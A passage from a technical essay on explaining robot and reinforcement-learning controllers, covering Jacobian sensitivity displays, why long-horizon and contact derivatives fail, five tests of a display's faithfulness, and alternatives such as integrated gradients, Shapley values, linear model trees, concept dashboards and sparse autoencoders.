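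*BP-MPC* (2023) describes a recursion that updates the derivatives of a closed-loop trajectory with respect to a controller's settings as each new state is measured. A display could use the same approach to show how earlier sensor errors affected the present state. Showing how errors would affect future states is harder, because the display also has to predict the states that the robot will visit.

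For a prediction, one chooses an outcome, such as the robot's height in half a second, and works backwards. If gₜ is the derivative of that outcome with respect to the state at step t, then

gₜ = Mₜᵀgₜ₊₁

and the outcome's derivative with respect to the inputs at step t, where only the reading changes, is gₜ₊₁ᵀBₜJₜ. One backward pass covers every input at every step. Kim and colleagues give a recursion of this form for training controllers, with extra terms for costs along the way.

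The computation is fast enough for a live display for some robots. One such robot has a state of 37 numbers, and each training update simulated 20 control steps, or half a second, and differentiated through them. On a desktop processor, 5,000 updates took 108 s, or about 22 ms each, so a display with the same horizon could refresh perhaps 40 times a second. Finite differences would be far slower. Testing 60 inputs in both directions takes 120 simulated runs of 20 control steps each. With 25 simulation steps per control step, that is 60,000 simulation steps per refresh.

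Code written for training may leave out the BJC term, which a display needs. Kim and colleagues, for example, remove it by blocking derivatives from flowing through the observation into the network. A display built on their code would show how deviations grow without the controller's corrections.

Leaving out J can hide an input completely in a driving simulator. Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation*, report that the derivatives of a car's future position with respect to traffic lights and the road map are zero in the Waymax simulator. The simulator's equations of motion don't depend on either. A red light stops a car only through the driver or controller, so its influence can appear only if the calculation includes J. Because traffic lights have discrete states, a display should measure their influence by switching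 the light in a second simulated run instead of differentiating.

Learned models also introduce errors. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, describes a network that learned to simulate a video game around a fixed agent, so that derivatives could flow through both. When the agent jumped over a buzzsaw, the derivatives traced the jump to the sight of the buzzsaw just before it. But the simulator needed plain black backgrounds and sometimes kept running after the game should have ended. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) found that near obstacles, learned models increasingly underestimated the effect of control changes as the controls moved away from the training data. Such a model would make B too small, so the display would show the robot's future as less sensitive than it is.

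*NeuralExplorer* (2020) and *NExG* (2022) train a network on simulated runs to predict the sensitivity itself, which they define as the distance between two trajectories that start a given distance apart. This doesn't require derivatives and also works for large changes. But both vary the starting state, so a display of sensitivity to sensor errors would need new runs with errors in the sensors.

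Some uses need only a single number. Li and colleagues multiply the loop matrices over 20 steps and take the size of the product, which gives the worst possible growth of a small deviation. They use it to help trace a controller's failures to faulty training demonstrations. Their combined score, which averages three measures, beat a standard method in 18 of 24 comparisons, but this is only weak evidence for the matrix product alone. On a display, the number could serve as a warning gauge, though it wouldn't show which sensor was responsible. *COP* (2022) adds up the closed loop's sensitivity to uncertain physical parameters over a whole trajectory, so that a planner can choose a route where errors in those parameters matter less.

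The horizon should be long enough for lasting errors to build up. In the scalar example, the effect reaches 89% of its final value after ten steps. With a loop factor of 0.98 instead of 0.8, it would take 114 steps to reach 90%.

### When long derivatives become useless

If the loop amplifies deviations, a longer horizon makes the derivatives worse. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured this amplification for three reinforcement learning methods on seven simulated tasks. They used the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithm of the factor by which a small deviation changes per step. For the scalar loop, the exponent is ln 0.8 = −0.22 with feedback and ln 1.2 = 0.18 without.

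On simple tasks such as balancing a pole, two of the methods produced controllers with negative exponents, so deviations died out. On the four walking and running tasks, all three methods produced positive exponents. In one walking test, changing the torso's angle by 0.0005 degrees led to a clearly different movement after about 50 steps. These controllers still earned high average rewards, so a robot can walk well even if nobody can predict its later movements in detail.

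If the derivative grows by 10% per step, it reaches about 190 million over 200 steps. The real difference between two walking robots stops growing once their legs are at different points in the stride, but the derivative keeps increasing. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) found that the variance of such gradients grew exponentially for a simulated four-legged robot. *PIPPS* (Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the gradient's direction also becomes essentially random. Rescaling the bars wouldn't help, because their order and signs would be unreliable too.

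Contact makes derivatives unreliable even over short horizons. An exact derivative assumes that a planted foot stays planted, so it does not show that the foot is about to slip or lift. When Kim and colleagues trained controllers to walk without a prescribed gait, those trained with exact derivatives fell in nearly every test. Controllers trained with their own method, which smooths the contact only while calculating derivatives, learned to walk. Contact gradients are also zero when objects do not touch, as *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) notes, so the display shows no bar for an obstacle that the robot would hit after a slightly different step.

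Some simulators replace the sudden contact with a steep curve. Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, use a model that multiplies the contact force by 1/(1 + exp(−κd)), where d is how far the foot has sunk into the ground and κ sets the stiffness. With κ = 1,000 per metre, this factor has a slope of 250 per metre at the surface and 0.05 per metre one centimetre above it. A small error in the foot's height can therefore change the derivative by a factor of thousands. They simulate several copies of the robot with slightly different foot positions and velocities, and average the results. This gave steadier gradients, and their controllers worked on a real humanoid.

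Averaging derivatives fails if the outcome jumps. Suppose a robot ends up a metre to the left or right of a post, depending on which side it approaches from. The derivative of its final position is zero in every run, so the average is also zero, even though a small sideways shift at the start could change the outcome by two metres. The derivatives are identical across runs, so nothing looks wrong. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) warns that the variance of the gradients cannot reveal this kind of error.

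In such cases, measuring the change in behaviour directly is better. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) does this for controllers that imitate recorded movements and receive descriptions of each movement from two separate networks. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations in parallel and, at every step, shuffled one network's output between the simulations. The values stayed realistic but no longer matched the movement each robot was supposed to copy. The loss of tracking accuracy showed that the humanoid's controller relied mainly on one network, although the other could support tracking when trained alone. The method takes far more computation than a derivative and gives an average over many runs, so it suits an offline check better than a live display.

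## Testing whether the display is right

A faulty display can look as convincing as a correct one, so engineers should test it before anyone relies on it. The five tests below progress from quick code checks to experiments on the controller's behaviour. The order matters because a bug that the first test would catch can spoil the results of all the others. The pass criteria are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

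| Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| 1. Check the code | The display returns the known gains of a linear controller and matches finite differences to one part in a million |
| 2. Compare predicted and actual changes in the action | The error stays below 20% in every part of the trajectory where people will read the display |
| 3. Randomise the weights | The new display resembles the original no more than the displays of two random networks resemble each other |
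| 4. Disturb one input in closed loop | Inputs with long average bars do more damage than inputs with short ones, by more than runs normally vary |
| 5. Change the environment | Behaviour changes in the direction predicted beforehand, and a control change has no effect |

### Known gains and finite differences

A linear controller u = −Kx has the Jacobian −K at every observation, so an engineer can choose K and check the display against −K. The entries of K should all differ, at least one should be negative, and the number of inputs should differ from the number of actions, so that a transposed matrix, two swapped columns or a lost sign will be obvious. To also test the code for hidden layers, the engineer can build the linear controller as a ReLU network with biases large enough to keep every unit on.

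The scaling needs the same check, because the software may apply the standard deviations twice. Comparing the display with shares calculated by hand for one observation will reveal this mistake.

The next step is to compare the real network's Jacobian with central differences at, say, a thousand logged observations. In 64-bit arithmetic, with a step of 10⁻⁴ and outputs around 1, rounding adds an error of only about 10⁻¹². For a ReLU network, the comparison should skip observations where a unit switches on or off between the two test points.

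Both checks can pass even if the labels are wrong, because neither involves the physical robot. Someone should also move the robot 10 cm to the left and confirm that the input labelled "lateral error" rises by 0.1 m. The engineer then knows that the display shows this network's derivatives, but not whether those derivatives predict the effect of input changes as large as those the robot encounters.

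### Predicted and actual changes

The second test changes one input by a realistic amount, runs the network again and compares the actual change in the action, Δa, with the predicted change, JΔx. The total error over one part of the trajectory is

E = Σ|Δa − JΔx| / Σ|Δa|

An error of 0 means perfect predictions. An error of 1 is no better than predicting that the action never changes. The table gives the results for the toy robot at 2 m/s when its lateral error changes by 0.2 m in each direction:

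| Lateral error | Predicted change, left / right | Actual change, left / right | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | −0.04 / +0.04 rad | −0.04 / +0.04 rad | 0% |
| 0.4 m | −0.04 / +0.04 rad | −0.12 / +0.04 rad | 50% |
| 0.6 m | −0.20 / +0.20 rad | −0.20 / +0.12 rad | 25% |
| 0.8 m | −0.20 / +0.20 rad | −0.20 / +0.20 rad | 0% |

The display fails on both sides of the 0.5 m border, but this may not show up in a single error figure for the whole run. If the robot spent 95% of its time at 0.1 m and 5% at 0.4 m, the overall error would be only 5%. Engineers should therefore report the error separately for different conditions, such as straights and bends, or the swing and support phases of a step. Where the action hardly changes, the denominator of the percentage error is close to zero, so they should also give the error in the action's own units.

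Changing one input at a time can produce combinations that never occur. Another version of the test takes two logged observations half a second apart and uses the Jacobian at the first to predict the difference between their actions. This version needs no altered inputs and accounts for how inputs change together. But a log of calm driving contains only small differences, so testing on it provides little evidence of whether the display is right in emergencies.

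A report on such a test should state exactly what it measured, because researchers use "faithfulness" for several things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists definitions that are not equivalent. One is completeness, which SHAP scores have by design. A Jacobian usually lacks completeness, but it can still be a good predictor of small changes.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) scores explanations of game-playing policies by how well they support predictions. A language model uses each explanation to predict what the policy will do in a state the model has not seen. The benchmark treats SHAP scores as useful but possibly noisy evidence. It treats state editing, in which the tester alters a state and observes the policy's new decision, as inherently faithful because the answer comes from the policy itself. For the same reason, rerunning the network with altered inputs is the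 right standard for checking a Jacobian. Engineers could also give the display's users a prediction test, by pausing a replay and asking them how the steering would change if the robot drifted 20 cm to the left.

### Randomised weights

If replacing a network's weights with random numbers leaves a saliency map looking the same, the map can't be showing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test for image classifiers. They randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output, and compared each new saliency map with the original.

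Randomising the network's layers changed the plain gradients, as it should, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed the same however many layers were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave a mixed result. For a photograph of a bird, the pixel scores still showed the bird's outline after several rounds of randomisation because the input was part of the product. The ranking of the pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but with the signs included, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Testers should therefore compare signed entries as well as the lengths of the bars.

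Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, and the gradients again changed substantially. The equivalent for a controller that learns from demonstrations would be to shuffle the demonstrated actions.

A controller has far fewer inputs than an image has pixels, so unrelated rankings of its inputs are more likely to agree by chance. With four inputs, two unrelated rankings agree completely one time in 24. The test should therefore cover many logged observations and perhaps 20 random networks.

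The scales can also make a random network's display look like the original. For example, if the network takes its inputs in raw units and the display multiplies the derivatives by full ranges of 4 m, 0.6 rad and 3 m/s, derivatives of equal size would give shares of 53%, 8% and 39%. Bars close to these proportions mostly reflect the scales.

A plain Jacobian should nearly always pass the test, because it is a product of the network's weights and the slopes of its activation functions. A failure usually points to a software fault, such as a display that still uses an old copy of the weights. The test is more informative when the display multiplies the derivatives by the inputs' current values or cleans them up in some other way.

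Passing a weight-randomisation test rules out only one kind of failure. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed when the researchers built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how the tester randomises the weights.

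### The planted hint

To check whether the display points to the right input, the tester needs a controller whose most important input is known in advance, because randomising the weights doesn't show this. Greydanus and colleagues built such agents in 2017 to test their blur-based saliency maps.

"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" compares its method with Jacobian maps using example pictures from one type of agent, with no numerical rating of either method. The paper describes its own saliency score as an approximate derivative in the direction that blurs a patch of the image.

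The researchers trained agents to copy an expert's moves in three games, some with the hint pixels described earlier and some with random pixels in their place. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as people, and the maps clearly separated the two kinds of agent in all three games.

The 31 students in the survey described earlier also had to name the information each Breakout agent mainly used. After watching ordinary videos, 21 of them said the agent with the hint mainly used the ball, but after watching videos with saliency maps, 21 named the hint pixels.

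Greydanus and colleagues ran the test only with their own maps, so it doesn't show that Jacobian maps would have missed the hint. Engineers can repeat the test for a robot by training a copy of the controller with one extra input that carries the expert's command. The entry for that input should be close to 1 and the others close to 0.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, later found a weakness in the blur-based method. They applied the randomisation test to five methods that alter parts of the image, using 1,000 states from each of four games. The blur-based maps changed little when the output layer was random, although that layer affects the choice of move most directly. This happened because the method adds up the changes in the scores of all possible moves. When the researchers counted only the change in the chosen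 move's score, the maps depended much more on the weights. A method can therefore find a planted hint and still do poorly on the randomisation test.

### Disturbing one input in closed loop

The first three tests leave the robot's path unchanged, but the fourth lets the effects of a disturbed input build up. The tester disturbs one input throughout a simulated run, measures how much worse the robot performs its task, for example by its average distance from the intended path, and repeats this for every input. The tester then compares these results with the average bars from undisturbed runs.

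Researchers commonly evaluate explanations of reinforcement learning agents by removing the features marked as critical and measuring how much performance drops. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a bigger drop counts as higher fidelity. In the reverse test, removing the other features should make little difference to performance.

The result depends on what replaces the input. If the toy robot always drives at 2 m/s, freezing its speed input at 2 m/s doesn't change how it drives. Setting the input to zero, as in the earlier example of the disconnected speed sensor, makes the robot overcorrect every drift to the left. Shuffling the recorded speeds would have no effect, but it could make the robot drive worse if the log included slower driving.

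Huber and colleagues found the same problem with images. They started with a completely hidden game screen and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, beginning with the pixels that a saliency map ranked highest. A good map should quickly restore the agent's preference for its original move. The methods that performed best when black pixels hid the screen performed badly when random noise hid it. With noise, randomly generated maps beat all the methods in two of the four games, although some methods improved after the researchers changed how they altered the image. A tester should therefore use at least two kinds of replacement and accept the ranking only if it holds for all of them.

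A mismatch can occur even when the derivatives are right. Disturbing an input with a long bar may do little damage because the robot corrects the resulting errors, while a disturbance that pushes an input past a threshold may do a lot of damage even if its bar is short. In either case, the bars should be labelled "sensitivity" rather than "importance". Retraining without an input, as Yu and colleagues did with their walking robot, instead tests whether a new controller could manage without it.

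### Exact probabilities from model checking

Simulated runs give only estimates, and rare failures take many runs to measure. If a controller fails in 2.9% of runs, estimating this rate to within a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 1,100 runs. Disturbing each of 15 inputs in turn would take about 17,000 runs.

For some problems, probabilistic model checking can calculate the exact probability of a given event. It does this by listing every state that the policy can reach and the probability of each transition. COOL-MC, a tool built around the model checker Storm, combines this method with tests of the policy's inputs.

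In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to a policy that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for simulated patients with sepsis. The simulation has 717 states and is based on about 17,000 patient records. The policy receives 47 measurements and chooses among 25 combinations of doses.

Gross tested the inputs in two ways. Pruning sets all the weights leading from an input to zero, and the tool then recalculates the patients' chance of survival. Permutation, which Hill and colleagues also used, shuffles an input's values and measures how often the policy's choice changes.

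The policy gave patients an 87.5% chance of survival, the best any policy can achieve in this model. The worst possible policy would give 63.3%. Pruning showed that survival depended most on one input, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Permutation ranked the same input first in 93.4% of the states.

Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and warns that it may fail outside the model. The two tests support the suspicion, since they agree on the main input. They don't test the warning, because relying on past doses doesn't hurt the policy's performance within the model, and neither test changes how past doses relate to patients' health.

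*COOL-MC* (2026) examines a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank and has a 2.9% chance of running out within 200 steps. Pruning the inputs for the two freshest age groups of stock had by far the largest effect on this probability. But pruning these inputs has the same effect as setting them to zero, which means there is no fresh stock. The test therefore measures how the policy responds to a false stock level rather than to missing information.

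The other paper, *COOL-MC* (2026), studies the maintenance of three bridges and uses the method closest to a Jacobian display. It combines the absolute derivatives from all reachable states into one ranking. It also makes separate rankings for states in which one bridge is in poor condition and the others are in good condition, to check whether the policy becomes more sensitive to the damaged bridge. It tests whether precise information matters by replacing one bridge's ten-point condition rating with three coarse levels and recalculating the probability of failure. If the probability hardly changes, the exact rating matters little for safety, even if its derivative is large.

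These probabilities are exact only for the model, not for real patients or bridges. The tool also requires discrete actions and a policy without memory. To use it on a robot that steers, an engineer would first have to divide the range of steering angles into steps.

### Changing the environment

People often explain a robot's behaviour with claims that go beyond what the bars show, such as that it has learned to keep away from obstacles. The fifth test checks such a claim by changing the scene itself, in this case by moving the obstacle, rather than only changing a number in the observation.

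Atrey and colleagues did this for saliency maps of game-playing agents. The 46 claims in the survey described earlier came from only 11 papers, and 40 of the claims explained the agent's behaviour. Three claims had experimental support, and those experiments show how to check such explanations. In Ms. Pacman, researchers put an extra pellet beside a familiar route, and the agent passed it by, as if it had memorised the route. In Space Invaders, they turned a formation of enemies upside down, and the agent kept shooting from its usual side and failed to clear them. In the submarine game Seaquest, further runs confirmed that the agent usually died because it ran out of oxygen.

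Many of the other claims were too vague to test. One paper described an agent as having "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating in every claim which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results.

They tested three claims of this form, developed from watching agents play. They used Toybox, a set of Atari games whose internal state an experimenter can edit, so every altered screen was still a valid game scene. They made Jacobian, blur-based and object-based maps for each claim.

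In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. In Amidar, the player travels along a grid of passages while avoiding enemies.

| Game | Claim | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | The agent aims at a gap in the bricks | Moved the bricks sideways, in some tests with the ball and paddle | The gap's salience depended on where it was |
| Amidar | The agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Reset, randomised, froze or counted down the score | The agent earned different rewards, but the score's salience hardly changed |
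| Amidar | The agent notices nearby enemies and avoids them | Moved enemies closer or further away | Salience had almost no relation to distance |

The experiments did not fully support any of the claims, but they are stronger evidence against how people read the maps than against the claims about behaviour. In Breakout, the gap became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right, so the map did not show a general ability to recognise gaps. The agent may still have aimed at some gaps, because the researchers measured salience and not where it aimed.

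The score did affect play in Amidar. The agent did worst when the score jumped to zero or to a random number every 5 to 20 steps. Yet the maps showed little sign of this. For the Jacobian maps, the correlation between changes in salience and changes in reward was at most 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. A derivative can stay constant while behaviour gets worse, as the toy robot's did when its heading sensor was wrong.

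For the third claim, the researchers first looked for correlations between salience and distance in 1,000 frames of ordinary play. With the object-based maps, these ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers then moved the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04. For the Jacobian maps, the published correlations and p-values from this second step are all exactly zero. This may be because the maps were blank where the enemies were, rather than because the researchers measured no relationship.

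Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but can't confirm them. An engineer who sees a long curvature bar for a path-following robot might predict in writing that the robot will steer harder on a tighter bend. The engineer should also change an input with a short bar, such as speed, and predict that the steering will stay the same. Without this second test, almost any change in behaviour could seem to confirm the display.

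*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) included a control of this kind. The researchers trained Breakout agents with four learning algorithms and added up the saliency of all the pixels in each object. The bricks received about 60% of the total for two of the algorithms and about 20% for the other two. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the agents in the 60% group lost almost all their reward, while the others played as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

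The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, but plain gradients and two other methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks. This is good evidence that saliency can reveal a weakness that the agents' scores do not show. The evidence covers only a change of colour, however, and the same agents might respond differently if the bricks moved.

A second experiment used versions of Pong with two balls. Each agent played 100 trials in which it could reach either ball but not both. Agents usually went for the ball with the higher saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Agents that earned nothing for hitting the second ball still sometimes went for it, and their saliency maps had shown some sensitivity to it.

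The last experiment is less conclusive. Agents controlling a simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press one of four coloured buttons. The maps suggested that the agents relied more on sensing the arm's joints and muscles than on seeing the buttons, which were always in the same places. Beylier and colleagues then trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm, and these agents were more sensitive to the sight of the buttons. But they also scored far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the two groups differed in more than their use of vision. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones and see whether they still reached for the old positions.

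## Choosing another explanation when the Jacobian is not enough

A Jacobian display can pass every test and still be of little use to someone who wants to know why the robot is braking or what rule it follows. For a robot that works from camera images, even a correct Jacobian covers thousands of unnamed inputs. Other methods suit these questions better, but they need more computation, more data or both.

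### What made this action differ from normal

A specific observation, the reference input x′, has to represent "normal". Integrated gradients and Shapley values both take the difference between the current action and the action at x′ and divide it among the inputs.

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the reference to the current observation x. It averages each derivative along the line and multiplies it by the input's total change:

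IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In practice the integral becomes an average over a number of steps, typically 50 according to He and colleagues.

Suppose the toy robot is 0.8 m to the left of its path, with a heading error of 0.1 rad, a curvature of 0.05 per metre and a speed of 2 m/s. It steers at −0.44 rad. At the reference, it drives at the same speed along a straight path with no error, and its steering is zero. Along the line from the reference to the current input, the derivative for lateral error is −0.2 for the first 62.5% and −1.0 for the rest. The average is −0.5, so the score for lateral error is −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.40 rad. Heading error scores −0.10 and curvature +0.06, and the three scores add up to −0.44. Approximating the averages with 50 evenly spaced steps gives a total of −0.443. Comparing this total with the actual change in steering is a quick way to check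 that there are enough steps.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs switch from their reference values to their current values one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the action when that input switches, taken over all possible orders:

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

S runs over every subset of the inputs other than j, and n is the number of inputs. f(S) is the action when the inputs in S have their current values and the rest have their reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before input j. SHAP, the best-known version for machine learning, defines f(S) as the average output when only the inputs in S are known, so its reference is a set of data instead of a single observation.

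The scores depend on the reference. In this table, the second reference is a robot standing still on a straight path, where the steering is also zero:

| Input | Reference at 2 m/s, either method | Reference at standstill, integrated gradients | Reference at standstill, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral error | −0.40 | −0.80 | −0.60 |
| Heading error | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Curvature | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
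| Speed | 0 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Total (rad) | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 |

h₂ is active along the whole line from standstill, so integrated gradients uses only the steeper derivatives. The Shapley calculation also includes orders in which speed switches before lateral error, and in those orders speed has no effect because the robot is still on its path. Each column is valid, so a display has to state both its method and its reference. A typical moment from normal operation is usually a better reference than zero.

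Both methods give credit to an input whose effect has saturated. In an example from He and colleagues, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the reference is 0 and the current value is 2. The derivative at 2 is zero, but its average between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying that by the change of 2 gives the full output difference of 1. In the earlier braking example, both methods would credit the obstacle with about 0.80 of the 0.90 command. They give each of the two redundant obstacle detectors described earlier half of the credit. These scores don't show that the command has stopped responding to an input, whereas a derivative near zero does.

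### What the answer costs

For a controller with 15 inputs and 4 outputs, the Jacobian takes one forward and four backward passes. Integrated gradients with 50 steps takes about 50 times as much. Exact Shapley values require one forward pass for each of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets, and every further input doubles that number. The times below are estimates for the drone microcontroller on which Hegre and colleagues measured 93.4 µs per forward pass:

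| Method | Network passes | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 1 forward, 4 backward | 0.45 ms |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 200 backward | 23 ms |
| Exact Shapley values, 15 inputs | 32,768 forward | 3.1 s |
| Exact Shapley values, 4 groups | 16 forward | 1.5 ms |

The last row treats the drone's position error, rotation, velocity and angular velocity as four inputs. This is faster and keeps the six rotation entries together, so they always describe a real orientation. Integrated gradients can still produce impossible combinations, even with groups, because halfway along the straight path between a level drone facing north and one facing south, all six entries are zero. It is better to interpolate between the angles and convert each point back into rotation entries.

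### A quadrotor that explains its turns

He et al. applied Shapley values to a network that flies a quadrotor around obstacles. The network receives a depth image and six measurements, such as the distance and angle to the goal. Ten times a second, it outputs a forward speed, a climbing speed and a turning rate. To compute the Shapley values at that rate, they used DeepSHAP, which approximates them with a single backward pass.

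The software describes each command relative to the reference, in words such as "slow down" or "turn right", and lists the inputs with the highest scores. At the start of one flight, the drone slowed down and turned right, and the angle to the goal had the highest score for both. At step 53 it slowed, climbed and turned right, but this time the image had the highest scores, and a heat map marked the edge of a rock. Over 20 flights and 2,858 steps, image features had the highest average scores for forward speed, and the angle to the goal had the highest for turning.

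The reference causes a problem here because the network still turns right at 4.15 degrees per second when the view is clear and the goal is straight ahead. A command to fly straight is therefore 4.15 degrees per second to the left of the reference, and the scores have to account for a left turn that the drone isn't making. He and colleagues acknowledge that some of the explanations don't make sense. The network reached its goal in only about 75% of simulated flights, so a strange explanation could come from a fault in the controller or in the attribution.

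For machines with several motors, Kim and Choi suggest weighting each motor's scores by how far that motor moves the robot's hand, then combining them. In their tests on robot arms, three attribution methods broadly agreed on the split between camera and joint measurements. In a door-opening task, some of the highest scores fell on parts of the image that had nothing to do with the door, but the arm still opened it. High scores in unexpected places are a reason to run an experiment, but they don't predict failure on their own.

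### A rule that people can read

Someone who has to approve a controller may want a rule that covers every situation rather than an explanation of one action. A linear model tree provides this. It is a decision tree with a linear formula at the end of each branch. At 2 m/s, two branches describe the toy robot exactly:

- If y ≤ 0.5 m, then δ = −0.2y − θ + 1.2c
- If y > 0.5 m, then δ = −y − θ + 1.2c + 0.2v

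Engineers build a tree for a real network by recording many observations and the actions the network chose, then fitting the tree to these pairs. Gjærum's thesis *Machine learning in robotics* describes how such trees can provide attributions and counterfactuals, which are changes to the inputs that would have led to a different action. In the first branch above, for example, a robot with a heading error of 0.1 rad and no other errors steers at −0.10 rad, and it would steer straight if the heading error were zero.

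Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas tested the idea on a simulated vessel in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022). The neural network docked the vessel by setting five controls, while the tree ran alongside it and supplied attributions in real time. Speed is rarely an obstacle. For 15 inputs and 4 actions, a tree ten levels deep needs ten comparisons and 60 multiplications, while the drone's network needs 3,136 multiplications.

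Fidelity, meaning how closely the tree matches the network, is the harder part. Gjærum found that building knowledge of the vessel into the tree made it more accurate and quicker to build. But a tree can match the network's actions well and still explain them poorly. Ordinary trees split on one input at a time, while the toy robot's true border, y = 0.25v, depends on two. If the tree splits at 0.5 m regardless of speed, then at 3 m/s and 0.7 m from a straight path it predicts −0.10 rad instead of −0.14. That error is small, but the tree's derivative with respect to lateral error is −1.0 and the network's is −0.2. More branches would follow the border more closely but make the rule longer. Engineers should therefore compare the tree's coefficients with the network's Jacobian, as well as comparing the actions.

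Another option is to replace the network with a model tree. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, which found attributions comparable to those from SHAP, suggests this could be done if an expert is satisfied with the tree's behaviour. The explanation is then exact, because the tree is the controller.

Later work on game-playing agents shows why explaining a network and replacing it are different goals. *ReShap* (2026) fitted decision trees, logistic regression and linear regression to trained agents, then had these simpler models play in the agents' place. In Ms. Pacman, the trees almost exactly matched the scores of two of the agents, while linear regression reached only 64.3% and 41.9% of those scores. Poor results are to be expected from linear regression, which amounts to using one Jacobian for every situation. The perfect match for a third agent is uninformative because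 that agent always made the same move, which every model could copy.

*ReShap* treats the game score as the main measure and agreement with the network, or fidelity, as a secondary one. For an explanation, fidelity should come first. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), one tree scored higher than the RoadRunner agent it imitated, with a fidelity of only 54.7%. That tree may be a good replacement for the agent, but it is a poor guide to what the agent does. In Ms. Pacman, by contrast, a logistic regression with 82.9% fidelity played badly.

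### Concept dashboards for self-driving cars

A planner that works from cameras and lidar has too many inputs to show as bars, and a decision tree that splits on single pixels would be unreadable. A concept dashboard instead shows quantities that people have names for, such as "close to cyclist".

Kenny, Tomov, Shah and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional published a method of this kind, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing planner and converts the planner's internal numbers into concepts, which the last part of the planner has to use to choose the car's path. The researchers trained it on 130 million driving scenes with labelled concepts and trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. *Inside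 the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports a difference in driving performance of less than 1% in a comparison with leading driving algorithms.

Two tests with a safety driver show what the dashboard adds. In one, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after researchers removed it. The dashboard provided a better explanation by showing that the planner had registered a stopped vehicle that wasn't there.

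In the other test, the car stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had reacted. The dashboard showed that the planner had not reacted to the cyclist. A separate emergency braking system had stopped the car, and the driver became more careful around the cyclist. In larger online studies with scenes from Las Vegas, the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. This result is stronger than those of most of the saliency studies described earlier.

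Because the last part of the planner depends on the concepts, changing a concept can change the car's path, but each number may still reflect more than its label describes. MIT News, in an article on another concept-based method, describes information leakage, in which a model also uses information outside the named concepts. A dashboard can show only the concepts on its list. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that researchers still have to show that the information arrives early enough for a driver to intervene reliably.

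An engineer can combine this approach with a Jacobian by differentiating the planned path with respect to the concepts. The concept values show what the planner has detected, and the derivatives show which of those concepts would change the current path if their values shifted slightly.

### Sparse features inside robot policies

Vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA and π₀.₅, turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most have no built-in concepts, so researchers look for concepts in the network's intermediate values.

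A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a long, learned list:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the direction of feature i, αᵢ is how strongly the feature is on, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of this sum plus a penalty on the total of the αᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero. Ideally, each feature that is still on corresponds to one thing, such as the gripper holding a bowl.

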